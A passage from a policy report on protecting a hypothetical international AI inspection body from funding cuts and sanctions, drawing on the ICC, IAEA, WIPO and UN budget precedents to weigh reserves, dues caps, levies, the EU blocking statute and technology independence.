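| Expert staff | AI companies, which compete for the same few people |

The United States has some control over every item on this list. An AI body could expect to keep its dollar accounts, software and chip supply after a finding against China, but could lose several of them in the same week after a finding against the United States. China would have fewer ways to retaliate, but it could still withhold dues and close its own data centres to inspectors.

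Staff are a less obvious weakness. Few people can test an advanced model well, and many of them learned how at the companies that build such models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the UN panel's 40 experts have their main job at a big American technology firm. Two of the 12 people who wrote the certification proposal worked for Microsoft. An inspector who hopes to return to a company may hesitate to write a damaging report about it. But a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people qualified to do the work. The UN panel's members must disclose conflicts of interest. If sanctions followed a finding, American inspectors could face the same legal risk as the ICC's American employees.

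### Why money can't replace access

An AI company usually keeps its most advanced models on servers that it owns or rents, so an outside evaluator tests them by sending tasks over the internet and studying the answers. To look for dangerous abilities, the evaluator may also need a version of the model without the usual safeguards, or records of how the company trained it. The company can end this access in minutes by cancelling the evaluator's account.

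Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. A chemical weapons inspector can store a soil sample and analyse it again years later. An AI inspector who lost access in March might know little by December about the models then in use, because companies release new ones every few months. Anyone could still download and test models with openly published weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), but would not learn from them what the company is training next.

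The IAEA has lost access after criticising a state. In June 2022 its board rebuked Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. The IAEA kept its budget and its inspectors, but it later reported that it had lost continuous knowledge of how many uranium-enriching centrifuges Iran had made.

The IAEA could still inspect dozens of other countries. Suppose an AI body had full funding and 200 inspectors, but only two major AI powers to watch. If the United States barred the inspectors from its companies after a finding against it, China would have little reason to keep admitting them, and within weeks they might have nothing important left to inspect.

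### Losing income and losing services

UNESCO lost its American dues in 2011 but kept its bank accounts. The ICC's members still pay most of its costs, but the court may lose banks and software suppliers if the main American licence lapses.

A body that loses income can usually carry on with less, but losing an essential service may force it to stop even if it has plenty of money, because it can't pay salaries from an account that its bank has closed. Other members can make up for unpaid dues by each paying somewhat more, as the Council of Europe's members did in 2022. To replace a bank or a cloud provider, the body has to find a company that can do the job and is not afraid of the same government. If OpenAI refuses to let an inspector test a model it has not released, no other company can provide that access.

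## How could an AI body's budget survive the loss of its largest payer?

An AI body that lost its largest payer would need to know how much more the other members would have to pay, and how long it could operate without that money.

### The arithmetic

Suppose an AI body costs $200 million a year, and a member that pays a quarter of that stops paying. To cover the full cost, the other members have to raise their combined dues from $150 million to $200 million, an increase of 33 per cent. In general, if the missing member paid a share s of the body's income, the others' dues rise by s/(1 − s).

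A reserve delays this increase. If the body spends C a month and loses a share s of its income, a reserve of R covers the gap for R/(s × C) months. The imaginary body spends about $16.7 million a month, so losing a quarter of its income leaves a monthly gap of about $4.2 million, which a $50 million reserve would cover for 12 months.

| Share of income lost | Rise in the others' dues | How long $50 million lasts |
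|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 11 per cent | 30 months |
| 25 per cent | 33 per cent | 12 months |
| 42 per cent | 72 per cent | 7 months |
| 50 per cent | 100 per cent | 6 months |

The last two rows show what would happen if an AI body charged members the way the UN does and then lost both the United States and China. Together the two countries owe 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget. Permanent members of the Security Council pay a larger share of peacekeeping costs than of the regular budget, and the two countries owed almost exactly half of those costs in 2025, according to the United Nations.

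### A cap on each member's share

The UN limits its reliance on any one country by capping each member's share of the budget at 22 per cent. The minimum share is 0.001 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*. In 1946 the United States owed 39.89 per cent, although it objected even then to paying more than a quarter, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Must Increase Diplomatic Pressure to Change the United Nations Scale*.

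In 1985 the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, proposed that no country should pay more than 10 per cent of the UN's budget. Kul Gautam, a former senior UN official, told Inter Press Service that Washington opposed the plan because it feared losing influence. If he is right, the United States turned down a cut of more than half in its contribution to keep that influence.

If the largest payers left, the other members would have to fund the whole budget, whatever the cap had been. A lower cap makes them pay part of the increase in advance. If the United States and China each paid 10 per cent of an AI body's budget, the others would cover 80 per cent from the start instead of 58 per cent, which is 38 per cent more. If both countries then left, the others' dues would rise by a further 25 per cent instead of 72 per cent.

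Governments would probably find it easier to accept the first increase while negotiating an agreement they wanted than to find 72 per cent during a quarrel with the two strongest AI powers. But they would pay the extra 38 per cent every year, even if nobody ever left.

### Automatic redistribution

The ICC's scale of dues comes closest to sharing out a missing contribution automatically. The court adjusts the UN scale for its own membership, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on the arrears of States Parties* (2025). The United States, China and Russia never joined, so the members' shares must add up to 100 per cent without them.

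If an AI body used the UN scale and adjusted it in the same way, Britain's share would rise from 4.0 to 6.9 per cent after the United States and China left. On a $200 million budget, Britain's dues would go from about $8 million to almost $14 million.

An adjustment like this covers members that leave, but not those that stay and don't pay. Loss of voting rights is a weak remedy for nonpayment. In October 2025, 13 ICC members owed the court too much to be allowed to vote, and one had been in arrears for almost two decades. An AI body's treaty could instead treat a share as missing after, say, six months without payment, and bill the other members for it. If the debtor later paid, the other members would get their money back.

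The main advantage of an automatic rule is that governments agree to it before they know who will stop paying. The Council of Europe had no such rule in 2022 and needed the consent of all 46 remaining members to replace Russia's contribution. But a finance ministry may refuse to accept an unlimited bill, and each departure makes the next more likely. If one member paid 25 per cent of the budget and another paid 15 per cent, the rest would owe a third more after the first left and two-thirds more than they originally did after both had left. A limit on how much dues can rise in one year would make the rule easier to accept, but the body would need other money until dues caught up.

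### Working capital and dues paid ahead

Most bodies keep a working capital fund for months when spending exceeds income. The UN set its fund at $250 million for 2025, and members advance the money in proportion to their dues, according to the United Nations. The UN's 2026 budget is $3.45 billion, so a fund of that size could replace the American share for about four months. By the end of April 2026, the United States owed eight times the fund's 2025 size.

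The UN's fund is large enough to help when a big payer is a few months late, but not when one refuses to pay for years. To replace a 22 per cent share for two years, the AI body, with its $200 million annual budget, would need $88 million, or more than five months of that budget. Members rarely like to leave that much money idle. The body would also have to be allowed to keep unspent money, which the UN has only recently begun to permit.

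If every member paid its dues two years in advance, the largest payer would build up its own part of the reserve. A member that stopped paying would leave behind two years of its own dues, however large its share. The body would also know from the first missed payment that it had two years before it ran short.

The ICC has tried a mild version of this. It expected sanctions in early 2025, so it asked members to pay as early as they could. By 28 February it had received 74 per cent of the year's dues, significantly more than by the same date in earlier years, and it had no serious cash problems that year. But the money arrived only months early, and it came from governments that wanted to protect the court, while a state that expects a finding against itself has the least reason to pay early.

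Requiring members to pay their dues two years ahead would be expensive at the start. A member that owed the AI body $50 million a year would have to pay $150 million in the first year, to cover that year and the next two. This would be particularly awkward for the United States, because Congress approves money year by year and the country has traditionally paid its UN dues late in the year. The treaty would also have to rule out refunds, or a member could leave and ask for its prepaid dues back.

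### An endowment

An endowment is a fund that a body invests, spending part of the returns each year. The United Nations University (UNU), a network of 13 research institutes with its headquarters in Tokyo, gets part of its income from an endowment and none from the UN's regular budget. UNU expects the endowment to provide $35.9 million in 2026–27, or 30 per cent of its two-year budget of $118.3 million, according to its *UNU Work Programme and Budget Estimates for the Biennium 2026-2027* (2026).

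Since 1999 UNU has limited its yearly withdrawals to 5 per cent of the fund's five-year average value, and its recent budgets use 4.5 per cent. At that rate, an income of about $18 million a year implies a fund of roughly $400 million. Most of the money came from governments that wanted to host an institute. UNU says its institutes without a large endowment are vulnerable when donors change their minds, and its governing council has urged caution about opening more of them.

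An AI body would need a much larger endowment. If it spent 4.5 per cent of the endowment each year, it would need $1.1 billion to replace a lost quarter of a $200 million budget, and $4.4 billion to cover the whole budget. Governments would have to give this money before they knew whether the body was any good. The body would also depend on financial markets and on the banks that held its investments.

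UNU is a limited precedent. It does research and doesn't judge whether states have kept an agreement, so a great power has had little reason to attack its finances. But even an endowment that paid only for the inspectors working on a disputed finding would make it harder for a state to stop them by withholding dues.

### Fees for services

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, hardly needs its members' dues because it charges fees for systems that let people apply for patents and trademarks in many countries at once. In 2024–25, fees supplied 95 per cent of its income of 976.4 million Swiss francs, with patent fees alone supplying 76 per cent (WIPO 2026). Dues brought in only 36.5 million francs. WIPO took in 144.1 million francs more than it spent, so it would still have covered its running costs if every government had refused to pay its dues.

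Governments could still block much of the fee income. An inventor usually applies through a national patent office, which collects WIPO's fee, according to WIPO's *Regulations under the PCT*. Under WIPO's guidelines, the office should then send the money to WIPO every month.

China's office received 78,648 of the about 275,900 international patent applications filed in 2025, and the American office received 49,032, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026). Applicants filed only 14,246 directly with WIPO. If the average fee is about the same everywhere, China's office handles roughly 22 per cent of WIPO's total income and the American office 14 per cent. WIPO therefore depends on these two governments almost as much as the UN does, even though little of its income comes from dues.

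WIPO is protected because its customers want the service. American applicants use its system for about two-thirds of the patent applications they make abroad, so a government that withheld the fees would hurt its own companies. WIPO also has very many customers, and the biggest, the Chinese company Huawei, accounted for less than 3 per cent of the applications WIPO published in 2025.

An AI body could charge developers for testing and certifying their models. But an AI company has little reason to pay for an inspection unless a certificate brings a benefit, such as the right to sell in other countries. Import bans like those that Trager and colleagues propose would give companies that reason. The United States could still forbid American companies to apply, but they would lose foreign customers and would probably complain to Washington.

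The small number of customers is a harder problem. Perhaps a dozen companies build the most capable models, and most of them are American or Chinese. If two or three stopped applying, the body could lose as much as it would if a large member withheld its dues. Its managers would also know that a harsh verdict might drive a customer away. Fees could reasonably cover the cost of each test, but they look like a poor way to pay the people who decide whether a state has broken the agreement.

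### A levy on data centres or models

A levy would make companies pay whether or not they wanted anything from the body. If the world had 500 large data centres and each paid $400,000 a year, the levy would raise $200 million, and the charge would be tiny compared with the cost of building a data centre. But if 300 were in the United States and China and both governments refused to let them pay, the body would lose 60 per cent of its income. To make up the loss, each of the other 200 would have to pay $1 million.

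A levy could therefore make the body more dependent on the major AI powers than ordinary dues would. Dues are roughly proportional to the size of a country's economy, up to a maximum, while a levy would draw its revenue from the AI industry, which is concentrated in fewer places.

Collecting the levy where companies sell certified models, rather than where they build them, would partly solve this. European tax authorities could charge an American company on its European sales without Washington's help. To block the levy, the United States would then have to pressure the governments collecting it, as it recently threatened to do over another levy.

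In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, met to decide whether to adopt a price on ships' carbon emissions. The United States said beforehand that it might impose sanctions, port fees, and limits on visas and port access on countries that sponsored the plan, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. ESG Today's *International Agreement to Decarbonize Shipping Delayed After Threats from U.S.* reported that the United States was also considering sanctions on individual officials who sponsored such policies. The members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year.

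Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) again postponed a decision on a carbon price for shipping on 4 December 2026. The charge can't now start before 2029, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026), and the US government still rejects any global carbon levy. Zaritsky and Patrick (2026), in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, treat the dispute as a test of whether countries can cooperate in defiance of the United States.

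The threats don't explain every vote, since Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had their own reasons to oppose the plan. The money would also have gone mainly to cleaner shipping, not to the IMO's staff. But shipping should have been easier to levy than AI. A foreign ship has to enter other countries' ports, where officials can detain it if it has not paid, while a data centre in Virginia never leaves American territory. If a levy on ships can't get past American opposition, an AI body should not rely on a levy on AI to pay its staff.

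### A combination

Caps, advance payments, reserves and redistribution need no cooperation from AI companies, and they work well together. Suppose the $200 million body capped each member's dues at 15 per cent of the budget, collected them one year ahead and kept a $50 million reserve. If its largest payer stopped paying, that member's last advance payment would cover the first 12 months. The reserve would then cover the gap of $2.5 million a month for another 20 months. The other members would have 32 months to raise their dues by 18 per cent.

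If both major AI powers stopped paying at once, the same arrangements would last 22 months, and the other payers would then have to pay 43 per cent more. They might well refuse, although by then the loss of access would probably be a bigger problem than the budget.

### Why full accounts did not protect the ICC

The ICC had few money problems in the spring of 2026. By 30 April it had received about 94 per cent of the year's dues. Its general fund held €118.4 million, enough for roughly seven months at its 2025 level of spending. It also had €13.3 million in working capital and €7.0 million in a contingency fund, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2026).

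Despite all this, the United States sanctioned the whole court less than six months later. It had no dues to withhold, so it threatened the court's access to banks, which the court needed to use the money it already had.

Cash can still pay for precautions. The court's members agreed to let it use the contingency fund, as an exception, for extra costs caused by sanctions, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). But purchases can also create new weaknesses. Donors had pledged €40.27 million to a fund for the prosecutor's office, two-thirds of it for technology, and in May 2026 the court's budget committee advised checking how far these purchases depended on particular suppliers and countries. An AI body with a large reserve would need to run the same check on where it kept the money and what it bought.

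### Who would correct a body that nobody could starve?

A large payer may object that a body whose money is safe has no reason to listen to it. Schaefer, who objects to equal voting at the UN, points out that the United States owes more towards the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets than 184 other countries combined. If an AI body wasted money or treated countries unfairly, members that paid very little might not bother to stop it. Withholding is the one form of influence that grows with a country's contribution. It has sometimes worked, as when the UN lowered the maximum share of its budget charged to any one member in 2000.

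But members can control a body's spending without each being able to cut off its funding. WIPO's members provide less than 4 per cent of its income and still approve its budget every two years. A committee then reviews the results, which for 2024–25 covered 84 performance indicators. United Nations University has an endowment, but a council approves its budget and the UN's auditors and internal investigators oversee it, according to the university's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The ICC's secretariat can't make a temporary job permanent unless the budget committee scrutinises the change and the members vote for it.

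These controls let members correct a particular fault, such as an unnecessary post or a badly planned project, and a government that wants a change has to persuade others that there is a problem. A state that withholds its dues doesn't have to persuade anyone or even give a reason, and it can't easily confine the damage to the work it dislikes. American arrears at the OPCW, for example, endangered work in Syria that Washington supported.

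Budget votes are also open to abuse, as the 2018 campaign against the OPCW's attribution team showed. An AI body could reduce this risk by adopting four-year budgets and a rule that the old budget continues if members cannot agree on a new one. Members could be allowed to reopen a budget early if independent auditors made a serious finding.

Weighting votes by dues would address more of Schaefer's complaint. Suppose a new budget needed two-thirds of the weighted votes, and members paid according to the UN scale. The United States, with 22 per cent, could not block the budget alone, but it could with allies who held another 12 per cent. This would give large payers a check on waste. The danger is that the United States and China could also block a budget together, and they might do so to weaken inspections even if they agreed on little else.

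The body could also give small members more reason to care about waste by setting a higher minimum share. The UN's minimum was 0.04 per cent in 1946, according to the Heritage Foundation, forty times what it is now. In a body with a $200 million annual budget, the 1946 minimum would require each member to pay at least $80,000 a year instead of $2,000. The poorest countries might need an exemption, though, or they would have a good reason not to join.

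A large payer could be right about a fault and still lose the vote. It would then have to either accept the result or give notice, pay what it owed and leave. That is a harsher choice than the United States has faced at the UN. But a government found in breach will nearly always claim that the inspectors were wrong, and a right to stop paying on its own judgment would help it whether or not the claim was true.

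## How could its staff, bank accounts and computers be protected from sanctions?

Even with a large reserve, an AI body would need payroll software and a bank to hold its money. International bodies have a good deal of legal protection, but the basic rules date from the 1940s, when governments worried mainly about lawsuits, police searches and confiscation. Those rules offer little help when a bank closes an account.

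### What immunities cover

Most later agreements on the immunities of international bodies copy the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations of 1946. Under it, nobody can sue the UN without its consent, and governments may not search, confiscate or interfere with its property. The UN may hold any currency and move it across borders regardless of a country's financial controls. Its staff are immune from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say or do in their official work. The United States joined the convention in 1970, so it would violate the treaty if it froze the UN's own money.

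The ICC is not part of the UN and has its own agreement on immunities, in force since 2004, with very similar terms. The United States never joined that agreement, and neither did about a third of the court's members. Even if the court's powers apply to non-members, as its judges hold, its immunities in the United States would still depend on a treaty. The court also has a treaty with the Netherlands, its host state. Host states usually promise to admit staff, protect the building and keep the electricity and telephones working, but they don't usually promise a bank account.

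An American law, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, shields international bodies from lawsuits and their property from search and confiscation. But it covers only bodies in which the United States takes part and which the president has named in an order, and the president can withdraw the protection. In 2019 the Supreme Court narrowed this protection by ruling that people can sue these bodies over commercial activities, as they can sue foreign governments.

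These rules mainly stop courts and officials from acting directly against a body or its staff. With sanctions, a government instead gives orders to its own banks and companies. The 1946 convention protected Francesca Albanese as a UN expert, but the United States forbade Americans to deal with her, which did not require taking her to court. Washington can also argue that a freeze is not a confiscation, since the owner keeps legal title to the frozen money.

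General international law doesn't oblige a country to trade. In its 1986 ruling for Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo did not breach the general rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but did breach a commercial treaty between the two countries. A specific promise in an AI agreement not to restrict the body's banking and supplies would therefore give it protection that ordinary immunities don't.

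Countries also decide for themselves who gets a visa, unless they have promised otherwise. The United States promised in 1947 to let people with UN business reach the headquarters in New York. In 1988 it still refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 it refused one to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas.

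### Retaliation as a crime

Under Article 70 of the Rome Statute, retaliating against an ICC official for doing their job is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. *Ending impunity for atrocity crimes requires action*, a statement by the Canadian lawyers' group LRWC, argues that the sanctions on the court's staff violate this article, and the article's wording does seem to cover them. The court's usual limits on jurisdiction do not apply to Article 70 cases, so it could in theory charge American officials for what they did in Washington.

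The court has used Article 70 mainly against people who interfered with witnesses. In 2016, for example, it convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of the Democratic Republic of Congo, and four associates. It has not publicly charged anyone over the sanctions. If it charged Marco Rubio, its judges would have to rule on an offence against themselves and their colleagues, and a conviction would not reopen any bank accounts. Article 70 is probably more useful inside member states, which must criminalise the same conduct when it occurs on their territory or is committed by their nationals.

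### The EU blocking statute

A blocking statute forbids companies in one jurisdiction from obeying another jurisdiction's sanctions. The EU adopted one in 1996 in response to US measures on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex, currently US measures on Cuba and Iran, according to the European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?*.

To protect the ICC, the Commission would add Executive Order 14203 to the annex through a delegated act, a regulation it can adopt on its own. The European Parliament and the member governments would then have two months to object, according to Steptoe's account of the 2018 update, *EU Extends the Scope of EU Blocking Statute*. No single government can veto the act. The Commission adopted the 2018 update on 6 June, and it took effect on 7 August. At that speed, the Commission would have to act by early February 2027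 for the ban to be in force when the main American licence expires in April.

Suppose a French bank then closed Judge Nicolas Guillou's account because he is on the US sanctions list. The bank would be breaking EU law, and Guillou could sue it for damages. French courts would refuse to enforce an American judgment against the bank that rested on the executive order. The bank would also have to tell the Commission that the sanctions affected its interests. If disobeying Washington could seriously damage the bank, it could ask the Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions.

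The statute has some gaps. It doesn't bind Swiss or British banks, which is one reason Amnesty International (2025) asked the ICC's members for national blocking laws as well. The Irish subsidiary of an American software company would have to ignore the sanctions, but it could hardly keep a service running if its parent company switched the service off. The Commission describes the statute as protection for companies engaged in international trade and movements of capital, so a Dutch bank might argue that it doesn't cover a current account for someone who lives in The Hague.

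Campaigners and several governments have pressed the Commission to act for almost two years. Human Rights Watch (2025) wrote to EU foreign ministers in January 2025, before Trump signed the order. After he sanctioned four judges that June, Slovenia, Belgium and the European Parliament called for a listing, while the Commission said it was "monitoring implications" (Human Rights Watch, *EU Foreign Ministers Should Pledge to Defend Justice*, 2025). Guillou himself had asked for one by December (JURIST, *States Parties urged to act as ICC faces mounting threats*, 2025). Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, did the same in May 2026 (Middle East Eye, *Spain's Sanchez asks EU to block US sanctions on ICC*). The chairs of five European Parliament bodies joined the calls after the October designation (The Brussels Times, *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court*,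 2026).

The Dutch government, which has the most to lose as the court's host, has been more cautious. Quell reported that Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen called the statute the "nuclear option" but wanted it ready for quick use. He pressed other EU ministers on this three days after the court's designation, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Foreign Minister urges EU backing for ICC* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament united on protecting ICC against US sanctions* (2026) reports that parliament agreed the court needed protection but was divided over using the statute immediately.

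On 9 November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort. The Commission had set no date for using it, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026).

The EU has some reason to wait, because Washington has postponed most of the effects of its sanctions, which leaves time for diplomacy, and a listing would immediately force European companies to choose which law to break. But *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) argues that the Commission should act before the licence expires. The *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (Coalition for the International Criminal Court, 2026) reports that some European suppliers are already over-complying and warns that others may drop the court before the deadline. Suppliers usually decide months ahead whether to renew a contract, so a ban in April could come too late to influence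 them.

### What companies did over Cuba and Iran

The statute's record is fairly discouraging. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, the EU listed the American sanctions under the statute, but large European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a big gas project there, having explained that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, cut off several Iranian banks in November 2018. EU exports to Iran fell by more than half between 2017 and 2019.

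France, Germany and Britain also set up a company called INSTEX to let European firms trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in 2020, and closed in 2023.

Courts have given some force to the EU's ban on obeying listed US sanctions. In November 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank under US sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may end such a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it did so to obey the listed sanctions, the company must prove otherwise. A national court must also consider whether keeping the contract would harm the company disproportionately, which was a risk for Telekom because its parent earned about half its revenue in the United States.

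The statute worked better over Cuba, where the EU combined it with a complaint at the WTO. The United States agreed to suspend the most disputed parts of its Cuba law, and did so until 2019. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans because an American investment fund was buying it. Austria began proceedings under the statute, and the bank was able to reopen the accounts because the United States granted it an exemption.

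In *Defending Justice* (2025), the Palestinian rights group Al-Haq, which the United States later sanctioned, supports a listing but acknowledges that governments have seldom applied the statute and enforce it differently.

The ICC's business is worth very little to a bank, so a bank has less reason to risk an American penalty for it than for trade with Iran. But the court needs only a few suppliers to stay, whereas trade with Iran needed thousands of companies. Governments could also order a bank they own to serve the court. A listing would probably help a bank that wants to serve the court resist its own cautious lawyers, but it would do much less to keep a bank that wants to leave.

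### The ICC's own precautions

The court has tried to limit the damage from a sudden loss of services. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the court had paid its staff in advance for the rest of that year and was looking for other banks and software suppliers. Paying early costs little if a body already has the cash, but it only gives protection for the months paid for. If the imaginary AI body spent 60 per cent of its $200 million budget on staff, it would need $30 million to pay everyone three months ahead.

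The court keeps most of its precautions secret. Its president, Tomoko Akane, told a meeting of its members in December 2025 that the precautions would work only if they stayed confidential, according to *ICC has taken 'confidential' measures to protect court from US sanctions* (Asem, 2025). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the court has found a bank that would keep its account after April. At the same meeting, the president of FIDH, Alexis Deswaef, said that even the blocking statute was not enough and that the court needed access to banks independent of the American financial system.

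In October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, which a German state-owned company develops from open-source software. Anyone may copy and run such software, so no supplier can cancel it. The change covers about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 for Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025).

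The prosecutor's evidence is harder to move than office documents. The court has years of it, and defence lawyers could challenge it at trial if any were lost or altered in the move. Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026) lists the American products involved. In 2022 the court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company whose software stores and analyses evidence. In 2023 it began using eVault, from a Boston company. Microsoft also helped to build the wider system. In March 2026 Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar who studies the court's technology, said that the court was still working with Microsoft and that it was unclear how much progress it had made in leaving.

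The court also has a programme called Operation Tech Autonomy. The court's budget committee reviewed the programme and cybersecurity spending in May 2026, in a report to the ICC Assembly of States Parties. The registrar, who runs the court's administration, told the committee in a closed session that the court was taking measures in its most critical areas.

A body that leaves a large technology supplier also loses that supplier's security engineers. Hackers broke into the International Criminal Court's systems in 2023, and the court detected another targeted attack in June 2025. A body that runs its own servers has to defend them against state hackers, such as the Russian officers whom the Dutch caught trying to hack the OPCW from outside its headquarters.

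The precautions have kept the court working but have not prevented all the damage. According to ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026), the sanctions have delayed payments to victims. They have also set back one project for victims' medical care by more than a year, because a partner organisation had to withdraw. According to Jiji Press's *Unity to Be Tested at ICC Assembly after U.S. Sanctions* (2026), Akane indicated in late November that the existing measures were not enough now that the sanctions covered the whole court.

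### Pay, pensions and families

An AI body could promise to keep paying its staff whatever sanctions they faced. If 20 senior staff were likely targets and earned $250,000 each, it could set aside three years of their pay for $15 million. Pensions are also exposed. The ICC's staff belong to the UN's joint pension fund, which is based in New York, so they need an American licence to be sure of their pensions. An AI body could keep its pension fund in the host state and invest it outside the United States, though this would exclude the world's largest financial market and might lower returns.

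A guaranteed salary doesn't help a judge whose bank won't accept it. EU law gives every legal resident the right to a basic bank account with a payment card, but most cards depend on the American networks Visa or Mastercard. People in the Netherlands can also pay online directly from their bank accounts. The host state could go further than EU law and require a public bank to serve the body's staff and their families.

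Legal costs can be very high, because people who challenge a designation may need American lawyers for years. A legal fund would let an inspector sue, as three ICC judges are now doing, without risking her savings. For families, the most useful help is probably host-state residence and work permits that outlast the inspector's contract, along with banking advice paid for by the body. The body can't make the United States let an inspector's children attend an American university.

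### Secure jobs

A director who hopes for a second term needs the support of the governments she judges. ICC judges serve a single nine-year term, and an AI body could apply the same rule to its director and senior inspectors. They should also stay in office until their successors take over, so that a major AI power can't leave their posts vacant by blocking appointments.

The members should be able to dismiss a director only for serious misconduct or inability to work, and only after an independent inquiry. José Bustani won his case at a staff tribunal, but the OPCW had already replaced him. To prevent this, a dismissal could take effect only after the tribunal had reviewed it, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days. If the charges were serious, the director could go on paid leave during the review. These rules would make it harder to remove an incompetent director, but a fixed term would limit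 how long one could stay in office.

### Anonymous inspectors and the right to answer them

The United States has tied many of its sanctions to particular ICC rulings, which name the judges who decided them. The EU's Court of Justice also names its judges, but it issues a single judgment that doesn't reveal how each one voted. If an AI body's 15-member board published its findings this way, a government would have to punish all 15 members or guess who had supported the finding. But it could also sanction the whole body or its director, as Washington sanctioned Akane, apparently because she was the ICC's president.

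Inspectors' names are harder to keep secret, because inspectors need visas and a country usually learns who they are before they arrive. Countries can object to individual OPCW inspectors in advance, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced experts on uranium enrichment. An AI body could keep secret the names of the analysts who study the results at headquarters, since they never have to enter the country.

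A state accused of a breach has a fair claim to know who is accusing it. An analyst might have worked for a rival company or made a mistake that only an expert would notice. In the 1990s Peru tried people for terrorism and treason before judges whose faces and names were secret. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 1999 that this violated the right to a fair trial, partly because defendants could not tell whether a judge was biased. A state that risks a trade ban has less at stake than a prisoner facing a life sentence, but it still has some grounds to object to anonymous analysts.

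The body could keep the identities of the people involved secret and still share its evidence with the accused state. When OPCW inspectors take a chemical sample, the inspected country may keep part of it for its own tests, and at least two laboratories analyse the rest. An AI body could likewise give the accused state every task it had set a model and every answer the model gave. Both sides could then repeat the test on the same version of the model. Some tasks, such as questions about making a virus more dangerous, could safely be shown only to a few cleared experts.

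An outside reviewer who knew the analysts' names could decide complaints about conflicts of interest, and the director would sign the report and answer questions about it. This arrangement seems a reasonable balance for technical tests, because others can repeat them. It works less well when the evidence comes from a company employee who reports a secret training run, because the accused state can't judge a witness it knows nothing about.

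An unsigned report can also hide disagreement. In 2019 someone leaked an OPCW engineer's dissenting analysis of the attack on Douma, and Russia used it to try to discredit the organisation's whole report. Publishing dissenting opinions without names would make such a leak less damaging.

### Where to put an AI body, and what to run it on

The United States and China are poor choices for an AI body's seat, because either could refuse visas to staff and delegates. *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) notes that moving the ICC's 2026 assembly from New York to The Hague shortened it from 11 days to eight.

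Switzerland has its own currency and long experience hosting international bodies, but its largest banks depend heavily on dollar business and the EU's blocking statute doesn't apply there. An EU country looks like the best choice because it could offer the statute's protection, the euro and a large market that American companies don't want to lose. But the EU would gain influence over a body that might one day find against a European government or company. A second office with copies of all records, perhaps in Brazil or India, would reduce this risk and make the body look less Western.

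The body should collect its dues and pay its staff in euros, since dollar payments generally pass through American banks. It could keep its main account at the host state's central bank, though the host might need to change its law first. Banks can send each other euros through a system that the euro area's central banks operate. The United States has sanctioned the central banks of Iran and Russia, but sanctions on a euro-area central bank would disrupt American companies' business across Europe. The body would still need commercial banks to pay suppliers elsewhere, and should have at least two.

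The body could run open-source office software on its own servers in both offices from the first day, which is much easier than replacing a system later. For its tests, it should buy chips instead of renting them from a cloud company. Buying 1,000 AI chips at $40,000 each would cost $40 million, a fifth of its annual budget, not including buildings and electricity. The American designer could stop supplying updates and repairs, but the chips would keep working for some years. The body could use openly published models, including Chinese ones, to help analyse the test results.

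| Need | Best precaution | What would remain exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Euros at a central bank, paid three months ahead | Staff whose own banks refuse them |
| Office work and records | Open-source software, with copies in two countries | Phones, and defence against hackers |
| Computing for tests | Chips that the body owns | Repairs and newer chips |
| Tests of unreleased models | A promise of access in the agreement | The company and its government |
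| Inspections on site | Inspectors of many nationalities | Visas |

Even rich governments have not escaped these dependencies. In June 2026 the British Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the public sector relied on a few large technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The next day, Adshead's *EU unveils full-stack sovereignty package to build Euro tech muscle* (2026) described a European plan to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers of chips and cloud computing. An AI body with a few hundred employees can't do more than these governments can. It will have to buy its best chips from suppliers under American control or accept slower Chinese ones, and its staff will carry phones that run software from Apple or Google.

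The body could work around all of those for a year or two, but not the loss of access to unreleased models and data centres.

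## Can the agreement itself make retaliation pointless or too costly?

Reserves and backup suppliers help a body survive retaliation. The agreement that creates the body can also discourage retaliation by giving a government less to gain from it or more to lose.

### A simple model

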